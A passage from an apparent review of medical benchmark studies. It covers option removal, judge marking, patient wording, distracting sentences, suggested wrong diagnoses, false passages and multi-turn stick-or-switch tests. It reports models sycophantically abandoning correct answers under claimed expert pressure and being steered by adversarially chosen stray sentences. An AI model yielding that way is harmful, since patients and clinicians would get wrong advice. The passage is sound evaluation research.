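The two MedGemma models, the only ones with special medical training, lost the most. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that such training makes a model rely more on the options. Another possible reason is that the three models with the largest falls stopped reasoning through the case. They were the only three whose token use dropped by about nine tenths. Part of that drop probably comes from longer prompts in the multiple-choice runs, which also included research abstracts. But every model received the same prompts, and GPT-5.6 Luna needed only about 1,620 tokens for prompt and reply together, so Qwen 3.5 9B must have written some 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question when it saw the options. Without them, it wrote 530 at most. The MedGemma models' totals without the options were about 200 tokens including the question, which leaves little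 room for reasoning.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

A model might also do well on a published exam because it has seen the questions before. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the result tested the same knowledge as the original. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 9.3% of the questions and Qwen 3.7 Plus on 26.8%.

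If the models relied mainly on memorized answers, their accuracy should fall sharply on the questions they could not rebuild. With the options visible, they averaged 88.4% on the questions they had rebuilt and 81.0% on the rest. Without the options, the averages were 62.9% and 48.4%.

Accuracy held up at 81.0% on the questions a model could not rebuild, but this is only weakly reassuring. Those questions made up 73 to 91% of the total, so accuracy on them had to be close to the overall figure. A model may also have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it.

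The follow-up checks are better evidence against memorisation. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. Both runs judged that a reader could infer 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original question in any of them. However, the reconstruction prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, so few such details were likely to appear. In another check, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete the text. Telling them which exam collection a question came from did not help, and near-verbatim completions were rare either way.

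The accuracy gap between rebuilt and other questions seems to come from the questions themselves. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that had rebuilt it were no more likely to answer it correctly than those that hadn't. A question with distinctive options is presumably easier both to rebuild and to answer.

### Options without a question

Inferring the question from its options can also directly raise a model's score. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) hid the questions and asked three models to choose an answer from the options alone. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 44.1% of the time, GPT-OSS 120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On medical questions from MMLU, the models scored 48 to 52%.

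One of the questions GPT-5-mini answered correctly was about the newborn with the inward-turning foot, which Bedi and colleagues had used in altered form. From a list of a foot brace, two operations and "Reassurance", the model inferred that the case probably concerned a harmless foot deformity and chose reassurance. That takes medical knowledge, but not the ability to assess this baby's foot. GPT-5-mini got another question right by luck. The hidden question asked how quickly a dental material sets, and the model chose "3-4 mins" because it based its answer on how long a muscle relaxant lasts.

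The prompt told the models that they had been trained on the questions and should recall the answers, so some of these points may come from memory. These points also can't be added to the points for reading the case, because a model that can guess the answer to the foot question from the options would very likely have got it right with the case in view too.

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, had earlier found a smaller effect in older models. They gradually hid each question until only the answer options were left, and GPT-4o still scored 37.3%. The average for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B was 6.7 points above chance. On the free-text version, where the models then had neither a question nor options, they scored near zero.

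Singh and colleagues also gave both complete versions to people. When they had to answer in their own words, the three models lost 39.4 points on average and the people lost 22.3, more than half as much. The models' additional loss of about 17 points suggests that they depended on the options more than people did, although none of the three is a current model. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint; *Scientific Reports* published the final version that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

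### Percentage points on easy and hard questions

In the pilot experiment for *Green Shielding*, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini only on questions that ask for a diagnosis, 949 from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA. This excluded many questions that depend on their options, because "What is the diagnosis?" makes sense without a list. Hiding the options reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 59.9% on MedQA and from 23.2% to 19.3% on MedXpertQA. The paper reports these drops as 22.2% and 3.9%, but they are percentage points. The relative drops are 27% and 17%.

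The small fall on MedXpertQA does not mean that the options had little influence there. Adding them changed whether the answer was right on 24.1% of the questions. For accuracy to rise by only 3.9 points, about 14% of the answers must have gone from wrong to right and about 10% from right to wrong. On MedQA, the same arithmetic gives about 25% and 3%. (The model answered with some randomness, so a part of these changes would have happened anyway.)

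Multiple choice can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is when many of the options are tempting, as they are in MedXpertQA's ten-option questions. A model that knows an answer only vaguely may give it when asked openly, then abandon it when shown nine alternatives. With the usual correction for guessing, the multiple-choice score of 23.2% drops to about 15%, below the model's score when it answered without options.

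### Seven versions of every question

Cocchieri and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models keep their answers when the format changes. They gave eleven models about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU in seven versions:

- the original
- the right answer always at D
- no letters
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer
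- free text

For the free-text version, GPT-4.1 rewrote the final question so that it could be answered without a list of options, and dropped any questions that couldn't be rewritten this way.

| Model | Original version | Free text | Change in points | Right in all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | −4.8 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | −4.3 | 45.6% |
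| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 79.9% | −2.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.3% | 78.6% | −3.7 | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 | 8.9% |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 65.4% | 72.0% | +6.6 | 12.9% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 64.6% | 69.9% | +5.3 | 3.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 64.2% | 73.1% | +8.9 | 14.8% |
| MediPhi 3.8B (medical) | 62.6% | 72.1% | +9.5 | 11.6% |
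| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 67.5% | +11.9 | 6.3% |

The shares in the last column are low in large part because they include the version without a right answer, which tests something different (see the section on missing answers). Without that version, GPT-5-mini's share rises from 58.0% to 72.4% and MedGemma 4B's from 3.3% to 24.9%. GPT-5-mini still fails at least one of the other six versions on more than a quarter of the questions, although it averages 88% across them.

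Cocchieri and colleagues' free-text results contradict Nananukul and Kejriwal's. Without options, the larger models lost fewer than 5 points and all six small models scored higher. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that multiple choice underestimates small models because the distractors confuse them. The three medical models they tested did not consistently depend more on the options than the general models they were built on. Med42 and MediPhi gained slightly more from free text than those general models, and MedGemma gained less.

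### The same models with opposite results

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, but their evidence is weak because the result depends on how one measures the gap. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 percentage points with the options and by 13.4 without them. But the smaller models made 1.8 times as many errors as the larger ones with the options (22.7% against 12.7%) and 1.3 times as many without them (55.8% against 42.4%). Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge in their supplement that the gap doesn't widen when they compare odds instead of points, since the large models' multiple-choice scores are close to the maximum.

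The two teams' disagreement about how far accuracy falls is harder to dismiss, because both tested some of the same models on MedQA, and Cocchieri and colleagues dropped only 14 of its 1,273 questions.

| Model | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with, without options | Cocchieri and colleagues: with, without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6%, 68.2% | 91.8%, 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3%, 62.0% | 85.8%, 83.9% |
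| MedGemma 4B | 85.5%, 43.1% | 65.7%, 73.0% |

For the two GPT-OSS models, the two studies' multiple-choice scores agree to within about a point, but their free-text scores differ by more than 21 points. The models' medical knowledge can't explain this gap. MedGemma 4B is stranger because even its multiple-choice scores differ by 20 points. Cocchieri and colleagues ran the published model on their own computer, while Nananukul and Kejriwal used an outside service. Until someone finds the reason for the difference, the claim that MedGemma depends especially heavily on options deserves little weight.

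The marking rule is probably the most important difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge checked whether the tested model's answer was the same as the gold label. Cocchieri and colleagues' judge, Qwen3-32B, was given all four options and picked the one that best matched the answer. If none matched, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed whether the answer was a valid alternative.

For example, GPT-5-mini recommended antihistamine eye drops such as olopatadine for a patient with an eye allergy. The judge matched this to ketotifen drops, the listed option that works in a similar way. That seems fair, but a judge shown only "Ketotifen eye drops" might well have rejected olopatadine as a different drug.

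Showing the options to the judge brings back some of the help that the experiment was supposed to remove. If an answer is vague, the judge matches it to the nearest of the four options, which will sometimes be right by luck. The judge also had instructions to choose the "most precise and medically correct" option when several were similar. If it has more medical knowledge than the model it is marking, it could turn a half-right answer into a right one. Weak models presumably give vague answers more often, so they would gain the most, and this is the pattern in the results.

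Cocchieri and colleagues' explanation, that distractors confuse small models, may also be partly right. Letter preference is a less likely cause, because all six small models scored lower when the letters were removed and the options stayed. But distractors would have to reduce accuracy enormously to account for the result for Llama 3 8B, which scored 61.4% on MedQA with the options and 72.2% without them. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, its close successor Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% with the options and 35.1% without them.

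The amount of reasoning also differed. Cocchieri and colleagues told the models without built-in reasoning to think step by step in both formats, whereas at least some of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models reasoned far less without the options. GPT-4.1 was also given the options when it rewrote the questions, and was told to make sure that the answer could be matched to one of them, so the rewritten questions may have made it clearer what the examiner wanted.

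### Unanswerable questions and unfair marks

The main objection to large drops in score such as Nananukul and Kejriwal's is that they don't only reflect missing knowledge. Some questions can't be answered without their options, and some good answers are marked wrong because they don't match the gold label.

The first problem is serious for MedMCQA. One of its questions reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and without the options any true statement about that tooth would be a correct answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report removing such questions. When Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen MedMCQA, only about 3,000 of the 4,183 questions passed. If Nananukul and Kejriwal's models answered the unsuitable questions as well as the others when they saw the options, and got none of them right without the options, these questions alone would account for about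 22 points of the 36-point fall in the MedMCQA score.

On MedQA the same screening removed about 1% of the questions, so it can explain almost none of the 29-point fall. But the screening was not strict. It kept a question about a young woman's fingernails that depends on a missing photograph. GPT-5-mini guessed that she had an iron deficiency, and the second judge accepted this as a valid alternative. If the screening missed many such questions, missing information could account for more of the fall.

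A veterinarian's check of Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge doesn't rule out unfair marking. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 11%, which would lower measured accuracy by about 5 points. More importantly, the judge was meant to accept only answers that were the same as the gold label. Under that rule, rejecting a different but equally good treatment is correct, and a reviewer applying the rule will agree. Nananukul and Kejriwal also wrote a more lenient rule but report no scores for it.

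In *Green Shielding*, Li and colleagues asked two clinicians to review the judge that compared diagnoses. The clinicians usually agreed with the matches it accepted, but they often considered the pairs it rejected close or at least loosely related. This suggests the free-text score of 59.9% on MedQA is somewhat too low, though Li and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

The more generous procedure also makes mistakes. People who checked 300 of Qwen3-32B's matches agreed with 95.5% of them. A medical expert reviewed 200 verdicts on answers that matched no option and found 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. At most 10% of answers reached this second stage, so its errors can have changed the scores by only a point or two. Errors in the first stage could matter more. The checkers compared the answers with the same four options, so they might not have noticed that the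 list itself was helping.

A simple program is no substitute for a judge. In *MediQAl*, a collection of French medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o3 by overlap of words with the reference answer, but a language model acting as judge put o3 ahead by 82.2 to 74.3. Some smaller reasoning models also invented their own list of options while thinking and then replied with a letter from it, which no judge can mark unless the reply includes the text. (Free-text triage answers need yet another rule, because the judge has to grade their urgency, and this matters in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.)

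### How much of the fall is missing knowledge?

None of these experiments can show exactly how often a model picked the right option without knowing the answer, but some set rough limits.

About 6 of Nananukul and Kejriwal's 31 points come from lucky guesses, according to the usual correction. Unanswerable MedMCQA questions could account for up to 8 more, averaged over all three question sets. If they account for all 8, about 17 points remain for other causes, including missing knowledge, shorter reasoning and acceptable answers that the judge rejected. The GPT-OSS results on MedQA suggest that shorter reasoning and rejected answers could make up a large part of those 17.

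Singh and colleagues' comparison with people leaves a similar 17 points, but this measures the difference between models and people, not knowledge. In *Green Shielding*, luck explains about 6 of the 22 points lost on MedQA. Missing knowledge and strict marking account for the other 16, in unknown proportions. On MedXpertQA, luck is more than enough to explain the fall.

The drops in accuracy that Cocchieri and colleagues report are, if anything, too small. GPT-OSS 20B's score on MedQA fell by 1.9 points when the options were removed, but the loss of lucky guesses alone should have lowered it by almost 5. Either the distractors had been misleading the model, or the marking was too lenient. Lenient marking seems more likely, because the judge was given the options.

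Removing the options therefore lowers GPT-OSS 20B's score on MedQA by between 2 and 23 points, and the true figure is probably well inside that range. Narrowing it down would not require new answers from the models, because Nananukul and Kejriwal have published all the answers they collected. Someone could mark these again with Cocchieri and colleagues' two judges, then once more with a judge that credits valid alternatives but never sees the distractors. If the score for GPT-OSS 20B rose from 62% to about 80%, most of the reported fall would be due to the marking. If it stayed below 70%, the model would have a real weakness that the multiple-choice score doesn't show. That weakness would matter to the man with the sore calf, whose question doesn't come with a list of options that mentions a blood clot.

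## Patient wording, stray detail and suggested answers around a single question

Unlike an examiner, the man with the sore calf offers his own theory, that he pulled a muscle. He could also make spelling mistakes, tell a story about a neighbour or pass on the opinion of a cousin who is a nurse. When researchers put such text into medical questions and kept the options the same, many of the models' answers changed.

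Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on what the new text contributes. Here are some possible additions to the man's message.

| Addition | What it should do to the advice to see a doctor today |
|---|---|
| "my left caff is soar" | Nothing |
| "My neighbour's dog pulled a muscle last week." | Nothing |
| "A website says most calf strains heal with rest." | Nothing, because it applies only if the calf is strained |
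| "My cousin's a nurse and she reckons it's a pulled muscle." | Very little, if she knows only what the message says |
| "A doctor examined my leg this morning and thinks it's a pulled muscle." | Weaken it, because the doctor may have seen something that the message leaves out |
| "The hospital scanned my leg veins this morning and found no clot." | Probably reverse it |

Tone is harder to classify. A man who writes that his leg is "absolutely killing" him may be in more pain, or he may just write dramatically.

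### The same illness in a patient's words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested whether models do worse when the patient tells the story. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work troubles, and a patient who speaks of family and tradition and describes the body in metaphors.

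A separate model call then checked each retelling for every fact of the original case, and Singh and colleagues regenerated any retelling that failed. Three physicians also rated 300 of the retellings and reported no missing or altered facts in any of their 900 ratings.

Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, averaged 63.5% on the clinical retellings, 54.6% on those about money troubles and 53.1% on the metaphorical ones. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical one, and scores fell about as much for the larger models as for the smaller ones.

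Besides their voice, the patient retellings differed from the clinical ones in length and detail. They were over twice as long, half gave no numerical age, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that the missing ages explained a small part of the accuracy gap, but they could not detect any contribution from the length or the added details. In 84 of the money-trouble retellings, the generator had mistakenly pasted the whole original case at the end. No fact could be missing from these, yet accuracy was still 6.8 points below the clinical version. The generator also wrote the patient retellings at a setting that allows much more randomness, and the effect of this difference remains untested.

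The clinical retelling may also have made the cases easier. Eight of eleven models correctly diagnosed a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a dementia that first affects behaviour and language, when his case was told in the clinical voice. In the metaphorical voice ("I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there"), eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom. But eight models also chose Lewy body dementia in the money-trouble version, where the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things. The original case describes him as rude to customers, forgetful and bad with money. The clinical retelling replaced this with "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", terms that textbooks use for Pick's disease, so the models had less to work out. Singh and colleagues measure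 the loss against this retelling rather than the exam's own wording, so the loss from patient language alone may be less than ten points.

They then tried several remedies on the eleven models that could follow all the instructions.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
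| Instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Model first extracts the facts into a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Model first rewrites the account as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Singh and colleagues favour rewriting because it halves the gap without the losses that the fixed form causes. But the second column of percentages matters more to a patient, and rewriting does no better there than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning leaves a wider gap only because it also improves results for the clinical voice. Nobody has yet reported results from combining the two.

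Rewriting can also introduce false details. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age that the patient had not given, typically off by eight years, and between a fifth and a third contained an invented measurement or dose. The neutral rewriting in *Green Shielding* also led models to overlook more of the dangerous conditions. A hospital that adopts this remedy should at least keep the patient's own words visible alongside the rewritten account.

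### Tone, typing and gender

Much smaller changes can also affect advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to 61 cancer-patient questions written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. A small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the questions in an uncertain or colourful tone and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Simple programs added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put all the text in lower or upper case.

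GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times in free text. Llama 3 8B then classified each answer on three yes/no questions: whether it told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. Models' answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the table shows how many points each change added to that variation.

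| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Newly told to manage at home | No longer told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
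| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Every change made the models more likely to recommend less care, although for typing errors the increase in advice to manage at home was within the range of chance. Some of this advice was wrong according to clinicians' answers. A colourful tone added 5.9 percentage points to the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home (under-triage). Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed despite the rise in under-triage. After most of the changes, the models dropped a recommendation to see a clinician more often for women than for men.

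The results for extra spaces and lower case are the most convincing, because a program made those edits and they can't alter the medical content. The other results are less certain because a small model may change more than the tone when it rewrites a message, and gender is sometimes medically relevant. For example, one sample message is about when heart flutters call for medicine to prevent a stroke, and for years the standard score for that risk included an extra point for being female. The models tested are also old, so the effect sizes in the table are weak evidence about models of late 2026.

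### Stray detail

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built the test set *MedDistractQA* for *Medical large language models are easily distracted* by having GPT-4o add one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. The sentence contained a medical term from a wrong option, either used in a joke or comparison or applied to someone else, such as the patient's aunt or her fish. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 points, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average and general open models almost 11. Neither medical training nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant information made a clear difference.

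One question is about the virus causing painful urination and red urine in a six-year-old boy. In the added sentence, the patient jokes about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the single-stranded DNA option, even though it noted that the virus it associated with that option does not typically infect the urinary tract.

The word "hint" suggests that exam habits are partly to blame. Examiners rarely include irrelevant details, so a student who reads about a strange joke has some reason to wonder why it is there. The same model might ignore the joke in an ordinary message, in which case this test would understate its safety. But the weakness would matter in software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, because it will pick up many irrelevant remarks.

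Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the stray sentences more harmful. They had the open model GPT-OSS 120B write eight candidates of each kind for every wrong option, then kept the one that pushed that model hardest toward a wrong answer. In one case, the patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the expected blood finding from smudge cells to teardrop cells. When it reasoned in writing, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

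| Model | No stray sentence | *MedDistractQA* sentence | Sentence selected to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the selected sentences and found none that changed the right answer. The last column is still a worst case, since few patients will say the most misleading of two dozen candidate sentences. Even the middle column probably overstates the effect of ordinary chatter, because its sentences use terms from the wrong options. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant text again had no effect. Deleting the stray sentence restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models evidently had the knowledge to answer.

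### "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"

Patients also reveal what they expect by how they ask. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and a question about the treatment. Each question had a positive and a negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", with the same summaries for both. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each free-text answer reported a higher, lower, equal or uncertain effect.

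The two forms led to the same judgment 72.0% of the time, but even when the models answered the positive form twice, the judgments agreed only 76.2% of the time. The framing therefore accounts for about 4 points of disagreement, and chance variation in the answers or the judge accounts for nearly 24. Many of the disagreements may also be harmless, since "equal" and "uncertain" count as different conclusions.

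Even the 4 points might not all come from the patient's expectations. Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions for their comparison, and an oddly worded negative question like "How ineffective is X for Y?" could make answers more variable without making them more positive or negative overall. Plain language had no detectable effect on the framing gap, perhaps because the models were given the same trial summaries. The gap was larger in conversations of several turns, which the next section covers.

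### Another doctor's wrong opinion

A suggested answer puts more direct pressure on a model. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, gave eight models questions from MedQA and MedBullets and told them that other physicians had rejected an option that was in fact correct. They varied the tone ("ruled out" or "might not be") and the source (expert or novice physicians).

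They report that tone mattered most, that confident statements caused more errors than hedged ones, and that expert opinions caused more errors than novice opinions. GPT-4o was the most susceptible. Three small open models were barely affected and sometimes improved.

The finding about tone is uncertain because the supplement's list of prompts puts "ruled out" under the hedged tone and "might not be" under the definitive one, the reverse of the main text. The finding holds if only the list is wrong, but if the analysis used the same labels, hedged statements did more harm than definitive ones. The prompts also end by telling the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly", which reads like an instruction to believe the physicians.

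One published example shows that naming the right option can even help a model. The question asks which drug is *not* likely to have caused a man's breast discharge, and the right answer is bromocriptine. The prompt says that expert physicians ruled out bromocriptine. A reader could easily take this to mean that they ruled it out as the cause, which would make it the correct answer.

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study from an overlapping group, avoids these problems. It added a comment favouring the most plausible wrong option, from a "novice" or "expert" physician who was either "confident" in that answer or thought it was "probably" right. The open models tested readily gave up correct reasoning when an expert disagreed, though more time to reason made them more resistant.

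Suggested answers also mislead newer models. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) reports that five current models lost accuracy when the prompt suggested a wrong diagnosis, and lost more when it attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist, falling to 35.5%. Their stated confidence was then 41 points higher than their accuracy, and about the same for right and wrong answers, so a dentist could not have used it to spot the errors.

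### False passages, and true ones about something else

For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 questions and added to each a single false sentence supporting one wrong option. The sentence might misstate a threshold, reverse the order of two events or invent an exception to a rule. They gave some sentences no source and attributed others to the patient, a guideline or a hospital document. Eleven set-ups of recent models averaged 71.1% on the original questions and 38.0% with the false sentence.

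| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Correct answers lost after the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 11 set-ups | 71.1% | 51.5% |

Sentences that claimed authority overturned 69.5% of the correct answers. A panel of clinicians and clinical students reviewed a sample and judged that in 84% of cases the original answer was still right after the addition. Even if the models had changed their answers in all of the other 16%, they would still have wrongly abandoned roughly 36% of their correct answers.

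Appeals to authority do not always have such a large effect. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which 20 models accepted false medical claims in 31.7% of neutral prompts and 34.6% of prompts that appealed to authority. The type of text containing the claim mattered more, as models accepted false recommendations far more often from a clinical record than from a social media post.

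When Zhou and colleagues showed the models a sentence for every option, true for the right one and false for the rest, average accuracy returned to 70.5%. The models still got 18.7% of their originally correct answers wrong, but the true sentence helped them get enough others right to make up for it.

A true passage can also lead to the wrong answer, like the website's statement about calf strains. No medical study has isolated this effect, but *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did so with 959 general questions, for example about the minimum wage in a particular state and year. One passage correctly gave the figure for a different year, and another wrongly gave that same figure for the year in the question. The table shows how often six open models switched to the wrong answer on questions they could answer unaided.

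| What the model saw | True passage about something else | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| That passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the correct passage as well | 0.9% | 21.0% |

When the models were given a false and a correct passage together, they chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time if the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time if it came second. This is worrying for systems that search for documents and list the best match first.

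The result for true passages may help explain an odd finding by Vishwanath and colleagues. When they gave models excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The excerpts were presumably correct, but a correct excerpt about the wrong disease can still distract a model.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. When the only passage supplied was the true but misplaced one, wrong switches fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, because the models mostly abstained, as instructed.

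### When a model should change its answer

A doctor who never listened to colleagues would be dangerous, so these experiments cannot treat every changed answer as a failure of judgment. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on a certain kind of question and a colleague with probability *q*. They have the same information, make their mistakes independently, and favour no particular wrong option. If they disagree, the odds that the model is right and the colleague wrong, against the reverse, are

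[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)].

Leading models score about 95% on MedQA, and the usual figure for human experts is 87%. These scores correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 6.7 to 1 of being right, so when an expert suggests a different answer, the odds favour the model by nearly 3 to 1 and it should normally keep its own. For a model that scores 65%, the odds favour the expert by more than 3 to 1, and the model should give way. But in Lim and colleagues' study, the strongest models yielded most and the weak ones hardly reacted.

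These are averages, and even a good model will be unsure about some questions. If it gives its answer only a 60% chance of being right, it should follow the expert. It should also give an expert's opinion more weight than a novice's, so the larger effect of expert opinions is sensible in itself. The assumption of equal information is also often wrong. A colleague who has felt the man's calf knows things that his message doesn't contain, and the model may take an invented exception to a guideline for a real one it hasn't encountered.

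Most of the tests can't show whether a model is deferring sensibly or being gullible, because the advice in them is always wrong. A model that ignored every colleague would get a perfect score for resistance. A better test would mix good and bad advice from sources of known reliability and check whether the model is more accurate with the advice than without it. Hong and colleagues did something similar by varying which option their stray sentences pointed to. The average accuracy of four models rose to 78.5% when the sentences pointed to the right option, compared with 40.8% when they pointed to a wrong one. Those models were following any hint they came across, including remarks about parrots, which aren't evidence for any answer.

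Having to pick one letter makes the problem worse. If the man writes that a doctor has already looked at his leg and blamed a muscle, the model must either agree or disagree with the doctor. In a free reply, it could ask whether the doctor knew about the knee operation and, if not, tell the man to ring back today.

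## Questions asked over several turns of dialogue

Almost all the experiments so far put the whole case into one message and took one answer. The man with the sore calf will probably write several messages. He might suggest a new theory, object to the advice, or mention his knee operation only when the model asks about it. Researchers have tested each of these situations, and most models score lower than when they get the same cases in a single message.

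### Three kinds of conversation

| Design | In the calf case | What the model has at the start | What the design tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option per turn | The man asks whether it is a clot or a strain, then suggests a burst cyst, then cramp | The whole case and two options | Whether the model keeps a right answer when new ones come up |
| Answer challenged | The model says "clot", and the man replies that a senior nurse disagrees | The whole case and all the options | Whether the model keeps a right answer under pressure or argument |
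| Facts on request | The man writes only that his calf hurts | A small part of the case | Whether the model asks the right questions and uses the replies |

When the answer options are presented one per turn, or someone challenges the answer, the model already has every fact it needs. It can lose points only by giving in, by answering inconsistently, or because of something odd in the scripted dialogue. When the model has to gather the facts by asking questions, it can also fail because it did not obtain them.

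### One new option per turn

*CLEAR* showed models all the options at once. In a later paper, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, the same team (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented the options one at a time, a procedure they call "stick-or-switch". They tested the same 17 models on the same three question sets as in *CLEAR*, and every model answered without written reasoning.

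1. The model sees the stem with two options, the right answer and one random distractor, and replies with a letter.
2. If it chose correctly, the next message offers another distractor as an "alternative option" and asks whether the model wants to stick with its answer or switch.
3. This continues until the model switches or the distractors run out, which takes four turns on MedQA (the five-option version) and three on MedMCQA and the JAMA cases.

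The score after turn *T* is the share of questions on which the model has chosen the target answer at every turn so far:

C_T = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πₜ 1[ŷᵢₜ = yᵢ], with *t* running from 1 to *T*.

Here *n* is the number of questions, ŷᵢₜ is the model's choice on question *i* at turn *t*, and yᵢ is the target. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The brackets are multiplied across turns, so after one mismatch a question's score stays at zero, even if later choices match the target.

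If a model has a 93% chance of keeping its answer at each turn, then of 100 answers it would keep about 93 after the first turn, 86 after the second and 80 after the third (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). A model that changes 20 uncertain answers at the first turn and none afterwards would also end at 80, so the score at each turn is more informative than the final score alone.

The extra chances for error over several turns don't by themselves have to push a model's score below its score on an ordinary test. If a model with a fixed ranking of the options picks the right answer from a full list, it ranks that answer above every distractor, so it would also pick it at every turn. A model that always stuck to its first choice would do even better, because it would keep its two-option accuracy. In *CLEAR*, that accuracy averaged 76.6% on MedQA, compared with 57.4% when the models saw all five options at once.

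The actual average was 41.0%, 16.4 points lower than on the ordinary test. The table shows MedQA results for some of the models. Its last two columns come from a separate two-turn test, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Accuracy, one option per turn | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
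| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 28.7% | 85.0% |
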